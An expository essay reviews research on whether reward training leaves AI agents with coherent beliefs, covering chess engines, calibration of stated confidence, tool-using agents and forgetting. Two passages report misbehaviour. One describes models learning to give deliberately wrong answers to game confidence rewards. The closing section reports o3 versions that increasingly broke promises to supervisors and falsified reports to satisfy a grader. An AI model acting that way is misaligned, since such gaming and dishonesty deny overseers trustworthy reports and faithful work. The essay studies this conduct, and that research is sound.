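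Search can create contradictions that don't come from the network's judgment. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, traced most of the differences in Stockfish's evaluations of symmetric positions to the order in which it considers legal moves. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, the differences always disappeared once the search was deep enough. Leela searches differently, so this explanation may not apply to it. Comparing its network's raw output on rotated boards, without search, would be a cleaner test of what the network had learned.

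Even a clean result would concern facts that can affect Leela's decisions. Haque et al. (2021) report that one family of Leela's networks, apparently the family that Fluri and colleagues tested, learns by playing against itself. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* explains that the network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. These estimates guide the search and therefore the moves. If a pawnless position came up in training, a better estimate could help Leela win the game. Leela's developers also added an output that predicts how many moves remain, so a network trained with it is not strictly a reward-only agent.

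An error about a rare position reduces average reward only slightly, and training may correct it slowly, whereas an error about the lamp doesn't reduce reward at all, however often the agent sees the lamp. The chess results show that training on game outcomes can leave contradictions even among beliefs that affect decisions. This makes it less plausible that beliefs with no effect on decisions would automatically be coherent, but the chess experiments didn't test such beliefs.

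### A direct test with the lamp

No published study appears to have tested whether agents trained only on task reward have coherent beliefs about facts that do not affect their decisions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* does check decoded beliefs against Bayes' rule, but its agents are pretrained language models and the hidden facts matter to the game.

Existing methods would be enough to build a test of coherence. The lamp in the maze would stay bright or dim throughout an episode, with equal probability, and the agent would get a reading of it at each step that is correct 80 percent of the time. One group of value-learning agents would train in a maze where the lamp has no effect. Another would train in a maze where the treasure is worth 4 if the lamp is bright and 2 if it is dim. In the second maze, the lamp, like the floor tile, would affect the value of a correct turn but not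 the choice of turn. Untrained agents and agents trained with a predictive loss would provide further comparisons.

The maze with the variable treasure allows a direct check on the probe. If c is the agent's credence in "bright", the expected value of a correct turn at the junction is 4c + 2(1 − c), or 2 + 2c, so a value estimate of 3.6 implies a credence of 0.8. The investigator can compare this implied credence with the probe's output and measure any discrepancy before using the same kind of probe on the other group.

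The readings also provide a strong test of equivalence. Five "bright" readings and three "dim" ones should give odds of 16 to 1, or a credence of 0.94, in any order. An agent that remembered only the last three readings would have a credence of 0.02 if the "dim" readings came last and 0.98 if they came first. These credences can pass the complements test and even be calibrated given the last three readings, but they fail the equivalence test because they depend on the order of the readings.

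A network might still store the readings separately, in which case the probe would be combining them. To check, the investigator could shift the memory halfway along the corridor by the equivalent of one extra "bright" reading, then let the episode continue. If the agent keeps a running belief and updates it correctly, its final log-odds should still be 1.39 higher than without the shift. If the shift fades or grows, the memory isn't carrying the belief forward by Bayes' rule. Output dissimilarity would not help in the maze where the lamp is irrelevant, because every belief about the lamp earns the same reward there.

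If both groups passed, that would be evidence that habits of updating carry over from useful facts to useless ones. If only the agents with the variable treasure passed, relevance would be the likely explanation, because the readings, network and probe would be the same for both groups. Repeating the training from many random starting points would then show whether the other agents all departed from Bayes' rule in the same way. If reward left their beliefs about the lamp unconstrained, one would expect the departures to differ from agent to agent.

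## Applying the test to language-model agents trained with reward

Developers often use reward to train language-model agents to search the web, write programs and operate other software. Unlike the maze agent, these agents first learn to predict text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This stage, called pretraining, uses the logarithmic score, a strictly proper scoring rule that penalises errors about useful and useless facts alike.

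A language model therefore already has many beliefs when reward training begins. Reward training could preserve the beliefs it doesn't test, erode them, or change which of them influence the model's actions.

### What pretraining teaches a model about its own uncertainty

Pretraining scores a model on its token predictions, but the same answer can be worded in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore asked a model each question many times and grouped its answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. When models that had only been pretrained answered in a word or a sentence, this confidence matched their accuracy well.

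To explain this, Nakkiran and colleagues consider a model whose most common answer makes up 70 percent of its responses but is right only 60 percent of the time. The model could reduce its penalty by lowering the probability of every wording of that answer. If this correction is easy to learn, pretraining should already have made it. But it is easy to learn only if the model knows, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. A model that reasons at length before answering may not know this. Calibration was unreliable for such responses, and also after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests and often uses reward.

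Rewarding a model for correct answers can make the frequency of its answers a poor guide to its credences. Suppose answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. The model gets the best expected logarithmic score if it gives A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, those frequencies earn an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while always answering A earns 0.60, so the reward pushes the model towards always answering A. The model might still have a credence of 0.6 in A, but an investigator could no longer infer it from how often the model gives each answer.

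### Stated confidence when only the answer counts

An investigator can also ask the model how confident it is in an answer. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right earns 0.6 on average, whether the model says it is 60 or 100 percent sure. The stated confidence therefore doesn't affect the reward, just as the lamp doesn't in the maze.

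In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. One version received the ordinary reward for correct answers and stated its confidence only when tested. Another stated its confidence during training and lost reward according to the Brier score of that confidence. They tested both versions on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

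| | Correct on HotpotQA (%) | Calibration error | Correct on the other sets (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

After ordinary reward training, the model apparently claimed near certainty about almost everything, and its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37 only because it answered more questions correctly. A model that always claims certainty has an error equal to the share of questions it gets wrong. This model was right 63 percent of the time on HotpotQA and 53.9 percent on the other datasets, so constant certainty would give errors of 0.37 and 0.46, which match the figures in the table.

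After ordinary reward training, the model's stated confidence also did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher confidence 50 percent of the time, which is chance. The figure was only 54 percent before training, so the stated confidence had contained little useful information for reward training to remove.

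The trained model still contained some information about correctness that did not appear in its stated confidence. The average probability it gave to the tokens of its answer ranked a right answer above a wrong one 72 percent of the time on HotpotQA and 60 percent on the other datasets. A linear probe of the network's last layer did little better than stated confidence, at 55 percent on HotpotQA. The probe's calibration error was only 0.10, but this is weak evidence of a useful belief because a constant guess can also be well calibrated.

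### Paying for accurate confidence

With the Brier term, an answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong, where q is the stated confidence. If p is the true chance of success, the expected reward is

p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

If an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, the model's expected reward is 0.36 when it states a confidence of 0.6 and only 0.20 when it states 1. The highest expected reward for an answer with probability p of being right is p², so the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right. This agrees with the results in the table, where the Brier term greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy.

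Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the analysis of uncertainty that the model with the Brier term also wrote before stating its confidence. When Damani and colleagues left out the analysis, that model's error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model with ordinary training to write such an analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Calibration also improved on sets of questions that were not used in training. This is some evidence that habits learned where accuracy is rewarded can carry over to questions where it isn't. They carried over only partly, since calibration error was 0.21 on these questions, compared with 0.03 on HotpotQA. The improvement was also in the same kind of statement that training had rewarded, so beliefs that the model never reports might not improve.

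### Whether the stated confidences fit together

Damani and colleagues also tested coherence. They sampled several answers to each question and averaged the model's confidence in each distinct answer. Since at most one of these answers could be right, the averages should add up to no more than 1. After training with the Brier term, the sums on HotpotQA were close to 1. On unfamiliar datasets they were often higher, though still closer to 1 than after ordinary training.

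The reward never compared a model's confidence in one answer with its confidence in another. The improvement could have come from accuracy alone, since accurate credences are also roughly coherent. This would also explain why the sums were worse on the unfamiliar sets, where calibration was worse.

Other tests could show whether reward training makes beliefs about unrelated subjects less coherent. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) provides a method for measuring how closely models with only pretraining follow Bayes' rule when they read new evidence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) applies tests like those for complements and equivalence to a model's probabilities for related future events, both in separate conversations and within a single one. Separate conversations are the harder test because a model that can see its earlier answers can make later ones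 agree with them.

An investigator could use questions about politics or the weather to run these tests on a model before and after training it on mathematics. A control model that received the same amount of training with random rewards would help separate the effect of rewarding correct answers from the effect of further training.

### Confidence rewards that a model can game

Adding a proper score to the reward can favor deliberately wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the added term is the logarithmic score. An answer with a 60 percent chance of being right, stated with a confidence of 0.6, earns 0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = −0.07 on average. A deliberately wrong answer stated with a confidence near 0 earns more, almost exactly 0.

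Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards avoid this problem. The Brier term is safe with a weight of up to 1. With a weight of 2, a model that states its confidence accurately earns p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 1/2. The model would therefore gain by giving a wrong answer to every question it would probably get wrong anyway. Their experiments showed that models can learn this behaviour on ordinary question sets.

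Tan and colleagues prove a general result with the same form as Schervish's theorem. It uses quizzes in which a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), and declining to answer scores 0, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. They show that every reward without an incentive to answer wrongly is a weighted mix of such quizzes, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. The ordinary reward for correctness gives every quiz a weight of zero, so although it creates no incentive to answer wrongly, it also creates no incentive to state one confidence rather than another.

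### What happens to confidence when agents use tools

If reward does not constrain stated confidence, other features of the training may determine whether it rises or falls. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could search for information with agents that could run code, all using the same small language model. The table gives the average confidence, in percent, on questions the model answered wrongly in all three conditions.

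| Tool and questions | No tool | Tool, no extra training | Tool and reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 88 | 90 | 95 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 86 | 91 | 97 |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 97 | 92 | 87 |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 97 | 90 | 88 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 97 | 91 | 89 |

Reward training made the search agents more confident in their wrong answers and the code agents less confident, though both were far too confident in them before and after training. Xuan and colleagues suggest that search returns plausible but unreliable material, whereas running code exposes mistakes. But the search agents answered factual questions and the code agents solved mathematics problems, so the difference may not be due to the tools alone.

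When Xuan and colleagues added rewards for calibration, the search agents' calibration error fell by as much as 68 percent, and their accuracy was close to that of agents rewarded only for correct answers. The agents kept part of this advantage when they moved from a fixed copy of Wikipedia to live web search.

### Whether factual knowledge survives

Stated confidence can get worse without any loss of knowledge. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, ordinary reward training on HotpotQA raised average accuracy on the other six datasets only slightly, from 53.3 to 53.9 percent. Those datasets covered trivia, obscure facts, common sense, science and mathematics. Accuracy could have risen on some and fallen on others, and because it depends only on the answer the model gives, the model's credences in other answers could have changed more.

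*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) measured forgetting more directly. It rewarded a model for predicting the result of each action in a text-based game about household chores. This training lowered the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge from 77.3 to 74.9 percent. Training it instead to reproduce the same game descriptions token by token lowered the score to 67.2 percent. A stronger model trained on customer-service tasks lost only 0.3 points with the reward and 0.7 without it.

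So reward training did less damage than further text prediction on a narrow subject, even though text prediction uses a strictly proper score. That score penalizes only errors in predicting the current training data. When the data cover only household chores, neither method penalizes errors about chemistry. Reward training probably did less damage because the model learns from outputs it already tends to produce, which in these experiments changed fewer of the network's parameters.

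Reward can also bring out knowledge that a model already has. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) rewarded models for recalling facts without writing out any reasoning. Their recall improved on questions held back from training, and the paper attributes the gain to a shift in probability towards correct answers that the models had rarely given before. If reward can make known facts easier to recall, it might also make some harder to recall, so a wrong answer after training doesn't prove that the model has lost the fact.

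### Better decisions without better stated beliefs

So far the reward has been for answers to questions. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead trained some models to make good decisions and others to state accurate probabilities. In their synthetic test, the model sees a table of past cases that determines the correct probability for a new case. The model states its own probability in one conversation and chooses actions at nine cutoffs in others.

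They divide the regret of each decision into two parts. Belief loss is the regret the model would have if it acted on its stated probability. The optimization residual is the rest, which arises when the model doesn't act on that probability. Suppose the correct chance of rain is 0.5 and the cutoff for taking an umbrella is 0.4. A model that states a chance of 0.3 but takes the umbrella anyway has zero regret. Acting on its stated probability would have meant leaving the umbrella behind, which would have added 0.1 to its loss, so its belief loss is 0.1 and its residual is −0.1.

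Training the models only on decisions improved their actions without a matching improvement in their stated probabilities. Training them only on probabilities made their stated probabilities more accurate but didn't reliably improve their decisions. Rewarding both improved both, but the gains depended on asking for beliefs and actions in the same format during testing as during training.

This goes further than the argument about irrelevant facts, because here the probabilities did matter to the decisions. Good choices at many cutoffs tightly constrain the credence that a model's actions imply, but not the probability it states when asked. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned a shortcut from the evidence to the action, and don't assume that a stated probability is what the model really believes. Testing only what such an agent reports could therefore reveal incoherence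 that has no effect on its decisions, or miss incoherence that does.

### A correct answer followed by a wrong action

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) found a similar gap between what a model can report and what it does. The agents manage a small set of files, some of them locked, and must archive the unlocked log files without touching any locked file. From time to time, a background program switches one file's lock and announces which file, but not whether it is now locked. The agent can always work this out from the history it can see.

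Two language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, did this task with and without writing out their reasoning before each command. Without reasoning, 22.8 percent of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file in the log folder broke the rule, compared with about 2 percent with reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 15.2 percent without reasoning and about 4 percent with it.

To test what the models could report, Mouseli and Moayedi asked whether a given file was locked and compared the probabilities of "locked" and "unlocked" as the next word. When a lock hadn't changed since the history last stated its position, Qwen3-8B's answers were almost perfect, even without reasoning. Yet of its 112 violations involving log files, 106 were on files that the history listed as locked and whose locks hadn't changed since.

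Giving Qwen3-8B an accurate table of every lock just before the command reduced the share of its attempts that broke the rule from 49 to 32 percent on a fixed set of histories. With the model's own reasoning, the share fell to 6 percent. The table also led the model to attempt more moves, so the total number of violations didn't fall.

When a lock had switched an odd number of times, Qwen3-8B's answers without reasoning were worse than chance because they favoured the outdated value. Its own reasoning corrected many of these answers. Transferring activations between two versions of a history that differed in one lock showed that the model's answer about the lock depended mostly on activations at the words of the question, while its action depended more on those at the earlier history. The answer and the action therefore relied on partly separate computations.

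This experiment compared the same models with and without reasoning, not before and after reward training, so it can't show that reward caused the gap. It does show why a test of a language model's beliefs needs to alter the information as well as read it. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it used its own reasoning, but it did so in 43 of 114 cases when Mouseli and Moayedi gave it reasoning written for a history in which the file was unlocked.

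### Teaching prediction before reward

Reward training can also fail to teach a model things it needs to know about a new environment. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid while avoiding holes. Ordinary reward training raised one model's success rate on Sokoban from 16.3 to 25.6 percent. But its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts fell from 47.3 to 34.0 percent, because its solutions became less varied.

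Chen and colleagues then added a stage before reward training:

1. The model plays the game, describing the current position and predicting the next one before each move.
2. The researchers replace its descriptions and predictions with the true positions.
3. The model learns to reproduce the corrected records.
4. Ordinary reward training begins.

Adding the prediction stage and including the coordinates of important objects in the model's observations raised its final success rate to 59.8 percent on Sokoban, and from 22.1 to 70.9 percent on FrozenLake. The coordinates alone gave 52.7 percent on Sokoban, so the prediction stage added only about 7 points there. On FrozenLake, the coordinates alone gave 27.6 percent, so most of the gain came from the prediction stage.

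*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* also trained its models first to predict and then to complete tasks for reward. The prediction training raised success from 81.0 to 87.9 percent on the household game and from 38.0 to 43.7 percent on customer-service tasks. A control trained on the same data but rewarded only for correct formatting improved very little over the untrained model, so the benefit came from learning to predict.

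These gains concern facts that help with the task, such as where a box will end up after a push. Reward alone can leave useful knowledge unlearned, both in these models and in the foraging agents that needed a separate signal to represent their position. Better scores don't show that a model also learned details irrelevant to the task, or that its predictions stayed accurate once reward training began.

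### When reward changes which beliefs guide actions

A model can hold a belief for a long time before the belief affects what it does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied beliefs about the grader, the automatic process that scores a model's work during training. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that tries to satisfy the grader's criteria earns the same reward as one that tries to please the developers. We can tell which belief guides the model only when the grader's criteria conflict with what the developers want.

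The researchers created such conflicts by changing the models' beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the roles reversed. The documents described what each party wanted but not how a model should respond.

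They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reward training, none of which had received safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
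|---|---|---|
| Early in reward training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reward training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. Both copies had read about what both parties wanted, so the later model's choices depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. In some of its written reasoning, the later model recalled that the leadership wanted honesty and then broke the promise because the grader would check only whether the task was complete.

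The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, considers other explanations, including that a later model might absorb the documents better or respond more strongly to any authority. To test the second, the researchers set different authorities against each other on harmless matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence grew during training, while the outcomes of conflicts between users, the leadership and a fictional European law changed much less. The growth was clear in two of the four main coding tests, but results were mixed in the other two. The documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, since both early copies broke their promises much less often than the model had before reading them.

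These results complicate the idea that training on reward doesn't change beliefs that make no difference to reward. When the grader rewards exactly what the developers intended, a model earns the same reward whether it follows the grader or the developers. Yet training consistently moved o3 towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues argue that following the grader earns reward in almost any environment, so a model trained in many environments is likely to learn and rely on this strategy. The strategy also earns more reward than following the developers wherever the grader's checks fall short of what they intended. A belief about the grader that had little influence early in training can therefore later determine whether the model keeps a promise.
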